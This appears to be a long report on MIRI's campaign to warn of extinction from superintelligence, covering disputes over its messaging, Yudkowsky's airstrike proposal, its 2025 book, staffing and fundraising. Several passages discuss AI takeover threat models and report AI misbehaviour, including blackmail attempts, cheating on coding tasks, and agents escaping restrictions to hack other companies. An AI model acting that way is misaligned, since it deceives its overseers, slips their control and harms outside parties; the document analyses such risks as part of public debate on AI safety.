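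### The dispute over candour

Greenblatt said he would be happy if MIRI either wrote that misaligned superintelligence would "kill high fractions of humanity, including their children", or kept the stronger claim and seriously defended it against his arguments about kindness and trade. He warned that sympathetic people would otherwise have to distance themselves from MIRI. Someone also proposed the wording "AIs might violently take over the world".

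Duleba did not like describing the danger as a violent takeover, because it reminded her of the Terminator films, where humans band together and defeat the robots. She wanted to convey a total loss of control. She might discuss the stranger outcomes in longer documents, but she did not think audiences would be reassured to hear that aliens might buy scans of their brains. She did not consider going into detail "a useful way to spend weirdness points", a phrase that refers to the idea that an audience will accept only so many strange claims from one speaker.

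A critic pointed out that Duleba's own strategy had rejected advice to protect MIRI's credibility by not seeming weird. The critic added that Duleba had not answered the actual argument, which was that an AI might care a little about people, not that it would find human bodies useful.

Others defended the omission. One participant who had met policymakers thought the average policymaker would not feel deceived unless they had asked, in a long conversation, whether anybody might survive. Another proposed onion honesty, a rule that lets speakers simplify if listeners who later learn the details would not be surprised by the omission. The critic thought this rule was too weak because a clever advocate could follow it and still choose facts to steer the audience. The critic wanted speakers to share whatever would help people decide for themselves.

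The critic was right that Duleba's reason conflicts with her strategy, because she was managing how strange MIRI would seem. But this does not make the sentence dishonest. Someone at MIRI who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that aliens will rescue humanity can leave this out of a short speech without misleading anyone about the danger. If they think there is an even chance that most people will live, however, "everyone" is more than a simplification, because it leaves out something that even a listener who cares nothing for distant galaxies would want to know.

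### The sentence at three strengths

An advocate can adjust the claim to fit different beliefs, and still name death and loss of control in every version.

| Sentence | What the speaker must believe |
|---|---|
| "A misaligned superintelligence will kill everyone, including your children." | It would almost certainly take over, and almost certainly nobody would survive. |
| "A misaligned superintelligence would take control of the world for good. It could easily kill billions of people, and it might kill everyone." | It would almost certainly take over. Billions of deaths are about as likely as not, and extinction is a substantial possibility. |
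| "Nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely, and the chance that it would kill everyone is far too high to accept." | Present methods are unreliable, and the chance of extinction is larger than people should accept for the benefits. |

Greenblatt's figures support the middle sentence but not the strongest one. The weakest doesn't assume that disaster is likely, but it does require a judgement about how much risk is too much. Barnett accepted that there was some risk of extinction but opposed a halt, partly because he doubted that a pause would reduce the risk much.

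Yudkowsky and Soares made a broader claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title leaves out the word "misaligned", so readers will take it to cover any superintelligence built with methods like today's. The chance that everyone dies is then the chance that the system is misaligned, times the chance that a misaligned system takes over, times the chance that a takeover leaves no survivors. If each is 95 per cent, the result is about 86 per cent. With Greenblatt's 20 per cent for the last step, it falls to about 18 per cent, although the chance of a takeover is still about 90 per cent.

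In the comments on *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, the LessWrong copy of Howe's post, readers also disputed the strongest wording. One reader, Seth, thought that "if we build it we all die" exaggerates what people collectively know, so opponents could mock MIRI as foolish or deceptive without discussing the risk. He suggested saying that alignment might be very difficult, so developers should have a very sound safety case before they build systems smarter than humans.

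A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the stronger statement does not depend on alignment being hard, because even if it were easy, everyone could still die if companies built superintelligence before anyone had done the alignment work. Seth answered that the companies were doing some of that work and would probably take it more seriously once they had a capable agent.

Seth also wanted MIRI to report the range of expert opinion. He argued that if some experts say 99 per cent and others 1 per cent, a 50 per cent chance of everyone dying is alarming enough. He later conceded that some people would hear 50 per cent and choose to "roll the dice". The MIRI employee replied that MIRI speaks only for itself and has never claimed to represent a consensus.

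MIRI can answer most of Seth's objection without weakening its message by saying "we expect it to kill everyone" instead of "it will kill everyone". The new wording is almost as short, makes clear that this is MIRI's own forecast, and follows Howe's rule about expressing uncertainty. An official can then ask what others expect and why they differ.

None of these wordings explains how the disaster would happen. One commenter thought that US policymakers see little difference between a threat to national security and a threat to every human life, and that even from "kills literally everybody" they would not understand that the AI itself was the attacker. The commenter preferred to call the danger a national security emergency and then do the extra work of explaining. That would probably get an official's attention, but the official might think of China first.

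### The sentence about airstrikes

Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, stated a policy as bluntly as MIRI states the danger. It called for an international agreement against large training runs and for governments to track every graphics chip sold. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, he wrote, governments should fear war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

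In the next paragraph he went further, and argued that diplomats should make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would run some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

Many readers took this as a call for nuclear war. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* presented Yudkowsky as asking people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his proposals were likely to cause. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum treated the article as a warning against accepting extreme plans just because a quick expected-value calculation favours them. A LessWrong user criticised him for wanting nuclear strikes on AI centres, then reread the article and corrected the criticism to refer to airstrikes and acts of war.

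Yudkowsky explained on Twitter that he meant governments should be willing to destroy a data centre that might kill everyone on Earth, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in response. He said he had not suggested nuclear strikes against countries that refuse to sign, and complained that people who are told to see something in a text will see it even when it is not there.

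His explanation corrects the claim that he wanted to drop nuclear bombs, but it confirms the more serious criticism that his policy accepts some risk of nuclear war. Whether that risk is reasonable depends mostly on how dangerous the data centre is. Let p be the chance that the data centre would kill everyone, r the chance that striking it starts a nuclear war, and f the share of humanity the war would kill. If the strike removes the danger for good, and we ignore the people it kills directly, it reduces expected deaths when p is greater than r × f.

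If r is 30 per cent and f is 50 per cent (both invented values), the strike is worthwhile when p is above 15 per cent. Someone who puts p at 90 per cent would therefore order a strike that would horrify someone who puts it at 5 per cent. Even a person who is sure that superintelligence would be fatal may doubt that a particular data centre will produce it, or suspect that its owner would build another.

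Yudkowsky did not hide any of this, so he followed the spirit of the rules Howe later wrote down. But he went straight from an intelligence report to an airstrike. One commenter thought he could have framed the article better for national security readers. Another noted that the idea resembles an escalation ladder, the increasingly severe steps states take to enforce a demand. Yudkowsky could have kept the airstrike but presented it as a last resort after warnings, sanctions and sabotage, which officials would have recognised as ordinary deterrence.

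The later attack whose suspect had apparently posted in PauseAI's online chat raises a related worry, that frightened people may turn to violence on their own. Yudkowsky's article was about governments acting under an international agreement. Its reasoning does not extend to a lone attacker, who is not enforcing an agreement and cannot stop the other companies. Someone who remembers only the claim that AI companies are about to kill everyone may miss this distinction. Anyone who states the danger at full strength therefore has good reason to say alongside it that only governments should use force.

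### Whether anyone can test the argument

Barnett's complaint that MIRI makes few predictions is most serious when MIRI claims to be nearly certain. He argued that if MIRI understood AI well enough to be sure of extinction, it should be able to predict something distinctive about the years before. Yudkowsky usually answers that endpoints are easier to predict than the path to them.

Commenters gave examples for and against the idea that people can predict an outcome without predicting the steps leading to it. Chemists can often predict how a reaction will end but struggle even to observe its unstable middle stages. A chess player cannot predict the moves of the program Stockfish, but knows that Stockfish will win. But an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit Earth can also say where it will be beforehand, and people who forecast the climate of 2100 also forecast that of 2040. A sceptic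 thought the chess comparison rested on too many assumptions: that humans and AIs are opponents in a game that only one can win, that the AI wants to win, and that winning means killing people.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, a person should multiply their odds on MIRI's theory against an optimistic theory by the ratio of the outcome's probabilities under the two theories. If friendly chatbots were equally likely under both, the ratio is 1 and they are no evidence for either. If they were 90 per cent likely under MIRI's theory and 99 per cent likely under the optimistic one, the ratio is about 0.91. Ten independent observations of this kind would cut the odds on MIRI's theory to about 39 per cent of their starting value. However, conversations with similarly trained chatbots are not independent, so a million of them do not count as a million such observations.

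Duncan Sabien, who works with MIRI, has argued that MIRI's core predictions are coming true. He listed emergent drives, deception, hacking and brittle proxies, which are stand-ins for a goal that stop matching it when circumstances change. If he is right, the theory is testable after all. But a commenter in the 2024 discussion had pointed out that if an observation makes someone more confident, the opposite observation must make them less confident. So MIRI's supporters cannot count deceptive systems as evidence for the theory without counting well-behaved systems as evidence against it.

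In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu objected in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relied on parables and invented stories. The chapter making the book's main argument for misalignment contained about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 on an imaginary AI company, but almost no research on real systems. The three reviewers run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they began by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world.

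The book's online appendix did list real cases, including Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail, another Claude model cheating on coding tasks, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots driving users to delusion and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares thought these cases fitted their theory that training gives AIs alien drives. Barnett and his co-authors replied that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all human behaviour and are rare in chatbots.

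The reviewers were also unimpressed by the argument that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives because developers train it to seem friendly. They compared it to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know a lot about why people share food, and nobody trained the colleague by rewarding whatever looked generous. But the reviewers are right that the possibility of hidden motives is not evidence that they exist.

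Barnett and colleagues also disputed the book's comparison between training and evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream, and that AI training will produce equally surprising desires. The reviewers replied that evolution can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain, whereas training directly adjusts every number in the network. They thought training was more like raising a child, who will predictably condemn lending at interest if everyone around them does. This is a good reason to expect training to control behaviour more closely than evolution did, but it does not show that the control will hold when the system becomes much more capable than its trainers.

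The reviewers wrote that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. They published before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions and hacked other companies. That incident makes it harder to argue that serious loss of control happens only in parables, but it doesn't confirm the book's conclusion, because the agents did not try to kill anyone.

### Whether there is only one try

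In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier said she takes the risk from superintelligence seriously but found the book less coherent than Yudkowsky's old blog posts. She mainly objected that the book relies on fast takeoff, a sharp jump from AI weaker than people to AI far beyond them, but barely explains why anyone should expect one. If AI improves gradually, she argued, researchers will have more than one chance to get alignment right.

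Collier also called the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". The book argues that AI will have alien values because developers train modern systems instead of writing them by hand. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. Systems trained on human writing might, if anything, be less alien. She noted that the book cites the hostile outbursts of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot but doesn't mention that developers have since made such behaviour extremely rare.

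A MIRI researcher replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's argument does not need a sudden jump. The book's fictional AI gains control of the planet before it greatly improves itself, because the authors wanted to show that the danger does not depend on such self-improvement. The researcher compared superintelligence to an asteroid detected late. Engineers know a lot about spacecraft, all of it relevant, but they get only one attempt to deflect the asteroid. Similarly, studying weaker AIs may teach useful lessons without giving anyone practice on a system that could take over the world.

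In the comments, Collier conceded that she had overstated the role of an intelligence explosion, but she still thought the story needed a large break with earlier systems. In the story, the AI thinks overnight and for the first time finds a workable plan to escape. A commenter replied that current models already have the same drives, and that the fictional AI was just clever enough to succeed. Collier asked why studying the failures of current models would not then help developers contain it. She also doubted that intelligence alone is enough to take over the world. For example, biologists had told her that the bioengineering in such stories would require many slow experiments.

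Collier's remaining objection was to the book's certainty. She thought it showed why present methods might fail, but not why they must. She would have agreed with a book called "If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die". The MIRI researcher, who is more optimistic than Yudkowsky, had already written that people could dispute his level of confidence and still warn the world that the risks are unacceptably high.

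## Changing the leadership and building a staff

When MIRI decided to campaign for a halt, it was still organized as a research group. Its chief executive concentrated on research and strategy, and one employee, Rob Bensinger, had done most of the communications work since 2014. In October 2023 MIRI announced new leaders and two new managers, and by March 2026 it had a communications team of thirteen.

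### The leadership changes

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, officially became chief executive in June 2023 after a trial that began in February. Nate Soares, who had led the organisation as executive director, became president. Eliezer Yudkowsky replaced Edwin Evans as chair of the board, and Evans stayed on as a member. Alex Vermeer succeeded Bourgon as chief operating officer, and Jimmy Rintjema became chief financial officer.

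Soares called his replacement "in large part an enshrinement of the status quo", because Bourgon had run MIRI day to day for many years. He wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths. Growing awareness of AI had since opened new social and political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use them.

In the online discussion of the announcement, a reader asked why low morale was a reason to keep the status quo. Bourgon answered that Soares had still been in charge and had shaped the organisation's culture. Most of the staff had found the outlook increasingly dire, and Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in their research. Both men showed their despair openly, and Bourgon thought such despair from the chief executive and the founder was rough on an organisation. He considered himself stronger at some parts of managing people and hoped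 to rally the staff.

Someone replied that the despair was sincere and reflected what the two men believed. The reader did not think this settled the matter, since even justified despair can make people work worse. An official may need to hear that humanity will probably die, but employees have to keep working while hearing it from their bosses every week. MIRI's strategy for the public does not mention this drawback of candour.

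Bourgon's promotion to chief executive gave him much more authority over decisions and made him responsible for MIRI's direction. The other changes mostly recognised what people were already doing. Vermeer had been running the operations team for some time, and Rintjema had gradually taken over the finances. Yudkowsky already sat on the board, and MIRI made him chair to acknowledge how much weight his views carried in its strategy. Soares kept his board seat and a central role in setting that strategy. Bourgon did not join Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's two most prominent thinkers, on the board.

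The three men also disagreed about which technical research was most promising. The board gave each of them a separate budget to fund research he believed in, on top of the projects MIRI funded as an organisation.

MIRI hired Lisa Thiergart to manage research and Gretta Duleba to manage communications. Thiergart was a computer scientist who had worked in machine learning laboratories and start-ups and had spent eight months on alignment research. She later dissented from the decision to rank communications above research. Duleba had led large engineering teams on Google Maps and Google Analytics before becoming a relationship counsellor. Like most of MIRI, she was new to political campaigning.

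### The communications team

According to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, the team had two people at the start of 2024: Bensinger and Duleba, who had joined full time the previous September. Harlan Stewart joined as a generalist in February, and Joe Rogero and Mitchell Howe joined as writers in late April. In *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) introduced himself as a former maths and programming instructor and former researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI. He expected the team to grow significantly over the coming year.

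The communications team made no further outside hires that year. In a May discussion of MIRI's strategy, Duleba said she hoped that by December she could trust the newest staff to write on MIRI's behalf without getting important things wrong. MIRI would then no longer depend on a few key people, and could publish faster and answer more journalists. She also admitted that the team was weak at commenting on the news, and that the new hires preferred to write things that would last.

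In late 2024, about half a year after publishing the strategy, Duleba stepped back from managing the team. She now works as Yudkowsky's executive assistant and helps with special projects. Duncan Sabien, who already worked at MIRI, joined the communications team and took over some of her duties. Howe wrote that some of the team were disappointed by how little they had published, although they had expected to spend the year building capacity.

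When MIRI posted its end-of-year update on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader found it strange that the post gave barely any details about what the organisation had done. A member of the communications team replied that MIRI had put much of its energy that year into hiring, setting up new teams, moving to a larger office and working on projects it would announce later.

In 2025 the team organised itself around the single goal of launching Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) counted roughly seven full-time communications staff, including both authors. It was unsure whether it would hire one or two more people or many more, partly because its future funding was uncertain.

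That month MIRI (2025) also advertised for two to eight new people, to start within three months. It wanted a social media manager, someone to build relationships with journalists and video makers, an analyst to track which explanations worked, and writers and editors. In 2026 it planned to try many ways of reaching people at once, so employees would work on very different projects and largely direct themselves. Most salaries would fall between $80,000 and $160,000, but MIRI also invited applications from national media figures who might be worth $500,000 a year.

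MIRI (2026) reported in its March newsletter that the team had grown "from 5 people to 13". The count of five presumably excludes Yudkowsky and Soares, whom MIRI had included when it counted seven in December. If so, MIRI made eight hires, the most it had hoped for. By June the larger team was publishing news and commentary seven days a week, so MIRI had begun to fix the weakness Duleba described in 2024.

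Turnover was higher among the managers than among the writers. In spring 2026, MIRI's *Team* page listed Bensinger, Rogero, Stewart (by then head of outreach) and Howe (lead media analyst). It did not list Duleba, Thiergart or Sabien, although Sabien co-authored work with Yudkowsky and Soares later that year. The writers therefore worked under at least two managers in their first year, while they were still learning what MIRI wanted from them.

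The Technical Governance Team grew more slowly than communications. It consisted of Thiergart and one researcher in April 2024, when Stewart wrote that MIRI wanted five to eight people by the end of the year. In spring 2026 the staff page listed four technical governance researchers.

### Finding someone to speak for MIRI

Yudkowsky still handled interviews after the new writers joined. Howe recalled that in 2023 journalists and broadcasters wanted more appearances from MIRI, and especially from Yudkowsky, than it could supply. Demand fell somewhat in 2024, but the team still wanted more spokespeople and found the role especially hard to fill.

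Duleba had written in the strategy that MIRI was not trying to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time, energy and endurance already limited what the organization could do. She was prepared to invest heavily in another public face if the right person came along. One reader agreed that MIRI's leaders were a poor choice for some audiences, and suggested finding someone more like a popular science presenter.

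The spokesperson role is hard to fill because, unlike a writer, a guest on live television can't ask a colleague to check an answer or revise it later, and so has to know the argument well enough to get it right the first time. Whoever takes the job also becomes personally associated with a prediction that many people find absurd.

MIRI has since spread the work among its existing leaders. Its media highlights from spring 2026 named Soares and Bourgon as speakers, and none of the new staff. Those two or the governance researchers had also held most of its meetings with policymakers and national security professionals. This protects Yudkowsky's time, but the organisation still depends on very few people for public speaking.

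### The hiring test

Duleba wanted people who wrote extremely well, could restrict themselves to valid arguments, and shared MIRI's view of AI. Candidates with one or two of these qualities were much easier to find than candidates with all three, but she insisted on all three for the first few hires.

Hiring is difficult partly because few writers meet all of MIRI's requirements. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one professional writer in ten writes well enough for MIRI, that one in five of those avoids persuasive but flawed arguments, and that one in twenty of those who remain agrees that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Only one writer in a thousand would then qualify. If MIRI dropped the requirement of prior agreement, twenty in a thousand would.

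The second requirement also conflicts with how many professional communicators work. An advertising writer or a political speechwriter can choose whichever true-sounding argument moves the audience most. MIRI's writing rules forbid this, so applicants with long experience in persuasion may have more to unlearn than others.

Knowledge of AI research was less of an obstacle. In the 2023 discussion, a member of MIRI's communications staff said that reporters usually asked questions such as why nobody could just unplug a dangerous AI. MIRI had a list of the couple of dozen most common questions, and answering them did not require a research background.

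Howe, a former teacher who had supported Yudkowsky's organisation since its earliest days, fitted the description unusually well, but he still found the job hard. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* he wrote that he was used to being the most careful thinker in the room, and that he needed some time to adjust to working in "an actually careful room". The whole team was struggling to apply its standards to writing for people who would not work through dense passages full of precise terms.

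Once the team was larger, Duleba hoped to hire good writers who did not yet share MIRI's perspective and train them in it. She thought it was easier to explain the risk to a competent writer who argued validly than to teach great writing to someone who already agreed. This seems right as far as knowledge is concerned, since a capable writer can learn the main arguments in a few months, but developing a prose style takes years.

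Agreement with MIRI's argument is harder to teach. The writers MIRI wants will examine that argument closely, and some careful people who have, such as Clara Collier, take the danger seriously but reject MIRI's certainty. MIRI also asks its writers to say only what they believe, so a new employee who understands the case for near-certain extinction but remains unconvinced cannot argue for it. MIRI could have that person work on the draft agreement or the news instead, where writers need not personally vouch for the strongest claim.

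Hiring only believers also has a disadvantage. Someone who accepted the argument years ago may have forgotten which step once seemed doubtful, and newcomers often need that step explained. A writer who came to the subject recently is more likely to notice when an explanation leaves something out.

For its larger 2026 intake, MIRI first asked for applicants from its existing network and planned a wider search on LinkedIn starting in January. Its first candidates therefore likely already knew its views.

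### Disagreement about audiences

The staff all agreed about the danger and the need for a global halt, but Howe was surprised by how much they disagreed about what the public was like and how to persuade it. By spring 2024 Duleba had concluded that these disagreements were a major obstacle to finishing anything, and they contributed to the delays in MIRI's publications that year.

The disagreement came from differences in experience. Senior staff had spent years arguing with intelligent people, mostly from their own circles, and knew many of the ways such people misunderstand the case. The new writers had taught difficult subjects to more ordinary audiences, some of whom would struggle with a technical argument. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work. For example, a senior researcher might want to add a paragraph answering an objection that programmers raise, while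 a former teacher might expect that paragraph to lose everyone else.

MIRI had expected the general public to resist its arguments because people in the technology industry had done so for so long. After seven months of media appearances and polling in 2023, a member of its communications staff wrote that ordinary people were far more receptive than MIRI had expected.

Staff and senior leaders met repeatedly during 2024 to compare their assumptions. They settled some differences at an August retreat, which the team considered a great success. In the following months they kept adjusting their priorities after talking to trusted advisers and people working on policy in Washington. This partly answered Akash's worry that MIRI would neglect officials' doubts.

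Settling other differences required outside evidence. Duleba collected her colleagues' views on how the argument fits together and how people respond to it, then checked them in long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI. Howe wrote that this confirmed MIRI's ideas "with some success", and Duleba's work led several colleagues to hold similar conversations with people they knew. Rogero tried services that test messages quickly.

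Long conversations are a good way to find where a particular person stops following, but they cannot show how common that reaction is. People who give an hour to someone from MIRI are also probably more patient than most readers. Quick tests can reach many more people but usually measure an immediate response to a short passage. By the end of 2024, the team had new hypotheses about its audience but had not yet tested most of them.

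MIRI did not wait for the answers. Howe wrote that in 2025 the team would publish more promptly, even when it was not fully satisfied with the wording, and would accept some awkwardness as a result. A year later MIRI was still looking for someone to measure which arguments worked. In its hiring notice, it imagined a colleague working with Palisade Research, another AI safety group, to test half a dozen metaphors for one common confusion, then passing the best one to Soares and Bourgon. Such a test would settle a dispute over wording by experiment, as Duleba had wanted to do in 2024.

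### Budgets and reserves

MIRI at first changed its strategy within a similar budget, mostly by moving effort from one kind of work to another. Between 2019 and 2023 it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year, with the peak in 2020, when its research staff was largest. It projected $5.6 million for 2024 and expected its 2025 spending to total about $7.1 million.

MIRI could afford this because a couple of large cryptocurrency gifts in 2021 had raised its reserves, which stood at about $20 million in October 2023. It had planned to raise funds in 2024, but it spent less than expected and its investments did well, so it forecast that it would end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. It called off the formal fundraiser and asked instead for early signs of interest, because it did not know whether people who had paid for alignment research would also pay for publicity.

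A year later the reserves were heading for $10 million. MIRI's median budget for 2026 was $8 million, although spending could exceed $10 million if it hired many people. The median included $3.2 million for outreach ($2 million for staff and $1.2 million for programmes), $2.6 million for operations, and $2.3 million for research, which also covered most of the governance work. Outreach got more money than research, which matched the order of priorities Bourgon had set out in January 2024.

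MIRI wrote that it had spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book had brought in, and that it did not expect any net income from sales.

### The 2025 fundraiser

MIRI wanted two years of spending in reserve, or $16 million at the median budget, so it set a target of $6 million for its first fundraiser in six years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risks, offered to match the first $1.6 million. Donors therefore needed to give $4.4 million to reach the target, and they gave about 41 per cent of that.

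MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists $1,802,437 in donations and $1,600,000 in matching funds. These add up to $3,402,437, or 56.7 per cent of the fundraiser's target, leaving it about $2.6 million short. The post also gives a total of $3,409,437, which does not match its itemised figures and appears to be a slip. MIRI's first count, in January 2026, was lower, at just over $1.6 million in donations, because some cheques, employers' contributions and other pledged gifts had not yet arrived.

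Most of the money came in the last week of the year. MIRI had received $514,853 before 25 December, and it took in more than that on 31 December alone. If giving had stopped at Christmas, MIRI would also have lost over $1 million of the matching grant.

About 350 people and organisations donated to MIRI. The 155 returning donors gave 62 per cent of the money, an average of about $7,200 each, and the 195 new donors gave about $3,500 each. Together, their donations covered less than a quarter of MIRI's planned spending for 2026.

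Some potential donors wanted MIRI to make a better case for giving. In the online discussion of the fundraiser, one reader noted that effectiveness-minded funders made other organisations answer detailed questions about their plans before supporting them, and asked why a rational funder should prefer MIRI. An employee replied in a personal capacity, saying they could not speak for the leaders.

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million.

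| Source | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Individual donors to the fundraiser | $1.8 million | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6 million | 10% |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9 million | 18% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million | 61% |
| Total | $16.3 million | 100% |

The gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves and made it more confident about hiring. Eight new employees at the top of the usual salary range would cost about $1.3 million a year before benefits and taxes. The gifts and the $10 million MIRI expected to have without a fundraiser would together pay for about three years at the median budget, or a little over two and a half years at $10 million a year.

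Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz's fortune largely financed, had already given MIRI a total of $15.9 million, more than anyone else on MIRI's *Top Contributors* page. His new gift suggests that the change of strategy had not put off the wealthiest supporters of AI safety, a risk MIRI had worried about in 2024. The gift was more than five times as large as the combined donations of all the fundraiser's individual donors, so MIRI may find it hard to keep a team of this size if he does not give again.

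## Producing and spreading the material

In its May 2024 strategy, MIRI divided what it publishes into "rock" and "wave" content. Rock content, which includes the website, blog articles and books, is meant to stay useful for several years. Wave content, such as interviews and social media posts, follows the daily news and soon goes out of date. Duleba wanted each kind to lead people to the other.

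### From an interview to a newsletter

Suppose someone who has never thought about extinction from AI plays an episode of The World Unpacked, a Carnegie Endowment podcast. The host, Jon Bateman, introduces Nate Soares as co-author of a book that "everyone in the AI world is debating right now". He calls Soares's proposal for a binding freeze on most advanced AI research controversial and questions him about it. The interview is wave content, which can make the listener curious but cannot answer every doubt.

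The listener then looks for the book or MIRI's website, which are rock content, and reads the argument in order and at their own pace. If it seems convincing, the listener may subscribe to MIRI's newsletter or follow its staff on social media. These are wave content again, and they regularly remind the listener of the subject.

People can drop out at each stage, because the interview bores them, the website confuses them or there is no newsletter to join. Duleba used the cycle to look for where MIRI was losing people, and concluded that it had a lot of work to do almost everywhere.

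MIRI already had an audience in early 2023, when Yudkowsky followed his TIME article with a TED talk. But its newsletter had not gone out since 2022, and Stewart did not revive it until April 2024. The website had outdated features and did not suit the new focus on the public. Someone who looked MIRI up after reading the article probably found little that a beginner could use.

### Why MIRI began with lasting material

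Duleba decided to start with rock content because she thought it would bring the most benefit over time. Suppose, for example, each interview sends 1,000 people to the website and 50 of them subscribe to the newsletter. One more interview would add 50 subscribers. If MIRI improved the website so that 150 of every 1,000 visitors subscribed, every later interview would add 100 more subscribers than before.

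The argument holds only if enough interviews follow. The median estimate among MIRI's researchers had been nine years until AGI, so a year of preparation took about a ninth of the time they expected to have.

This choice made 2024 a quiet year for MIRI. Howe listed three of Yudkowsky's appearances among the year's highlights: a panel for the website iai.tv in June, an interview on PBS News Hour in August and a conversation with the scientist Stephen Wolfram in November. Much of the team's other work was out of public view. Stewart and Duleba ran a press office that answered journalists' background questions and arranged conversations with documentary makers. The writers commented on allies' drafts, and MIRI representatives attended six conferences, including the SXSW festival and the hacker gathering DEF CON.

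The team also had projects it would not discuss. A staff member posting as Harlan wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI would announce its lasting communications projects later. He agreed that the staff page was out of date and referred readers to the newsletters to learn about new colleagues. Keeping the projects quiet until they were ready left supporters with little to judge the new strategy by in its first year.

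MIRI did respond to some current events. On X, Rob Bensinger answered *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely discussed essay about the race to AGI. Yudkowsky, also on X, argued that a superintelligence would not leave humans even resources that were trivial to it, which bears directly on Greenblatt's objection that sparing people would take almost none of an AI's resources. Stewart wrote an internal news bulletin about twice a week, later shared it with other organisations, and experimented with a public version.

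### The website

Duleba's strategy listed three possible products: a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference. The website was meant to make the basic case to newcomers and establish MIRI's credibility.

MIRI missed its planned 2024 launch dates. It had difficulties with web developers and changed its strategy partway through, but Howe thought the text was the biggest challenge. The writers had to explain ideas that were sometimes technical and upsetting to people who knew less about the subject than MIRI's usual readers. They made many false starts while trying to be approachable without giving up MIRI's precision. Disagreements within MIRI about what ordinary readers could follow made this harder.

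MIRI finally put the site online around the start of 2025, without a formal launch. It included a plain-language explanation of the AI problem and a shorter briefing, and the team kept revising it as early visitors commented. The briefing suits readers who may have little time, such as a legislator's assistant, and the longer explanation gives sceptical advisers the reasoning they need.

On the site's page about the organisation, MIRI tries to establish credibility partly through its history. It describes itself as the first organisation to work on aligning superintelligence as a technical problem, then admits that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". A newcomer could see this as honest or wonder why anyone should follow MIRI's next plan. Either way, the admission explains why a research institute is campaigning.

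### The book

The short general book became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, which MIRI announced in May 2025 and which came out on 16 September. The authors claim that if any group builds a superintelligence using anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They mean this literally. They also write that the situation is not hopeless, because nobody has built such a machine yet and people can still prevent it.

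Months before publication, Yudkowsky and Soares asked people who planned to buy the book to order it early, to improve its chance of reaching the bestseller lists. A place on a list can bring reviews and interviews, which reach people who would never have looked for a book about AI.

MIRI gave early buyers access to two online events. In August Soares talked with Tim Urban, who writes the popular blog Wait But Why, and in September both authors were to answer questions. MIRI also bought advertisements and held a competition to design them. Zvi wrote in *AI #134* that he saw one of the ads on the subway in launch week.

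MIRI also tried to get people to discuss the book. In *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025), MIRI published discussion questions for reading groups and offered to help find people to lead them and perhaps supply copies. Members of a group can notice where someone gets stuck, which Duleba had hoped supporters would do when talking with friends and family. In her strategy, she had asked people who knew about the risk but kept quiet to raise it again and tell MIRI what happened.

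The book drew support from prominent people with very different politics, including Whoopi Goldberg, the commentator Matt Yglesias and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. MIRI also gathered endorsements from Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Because of this range, neither party can easily dismiss the book as the other's cause, which helps a campaign for a halt survive changes of government.

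However, not everyone who endorsed the book agreed with its title. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote that he was sceptical that the current path would lead to extinction. He allowed that this might be a failure of imagination, and thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. His statement appears on a page of the book's website, *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, beside one from Fiona Hill, formerly of the White House National Security Council. Hill called the book an "eloquent and urgent plea" to step back from self-annihilation.

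The book reached number 7 on the New York Times nonfiction list. According to MIRI, interviews with the authors on programmes including The Ezra Klein Show, Breaking Points and Sam Harris's Making Sense drew millions of views. The New Yorker listed the book among the year's best so far. Reviewers were sharply divided. Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in the New York Times, while David Shariatmadari wrote in the Guardian that anyone who cares about the future has a responsibility to read it.

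By June 2026 the book was also on sale in seven other languages, including Spanish, Japanese and Korean. MIRI expected German and Mandarin editions later that year. The Mandarin edition matters most to the strategy because a worldwide halt requires China's agreement and a campaign run from California has few other ways to reach ordinary Chinese readers.

### The online supplement

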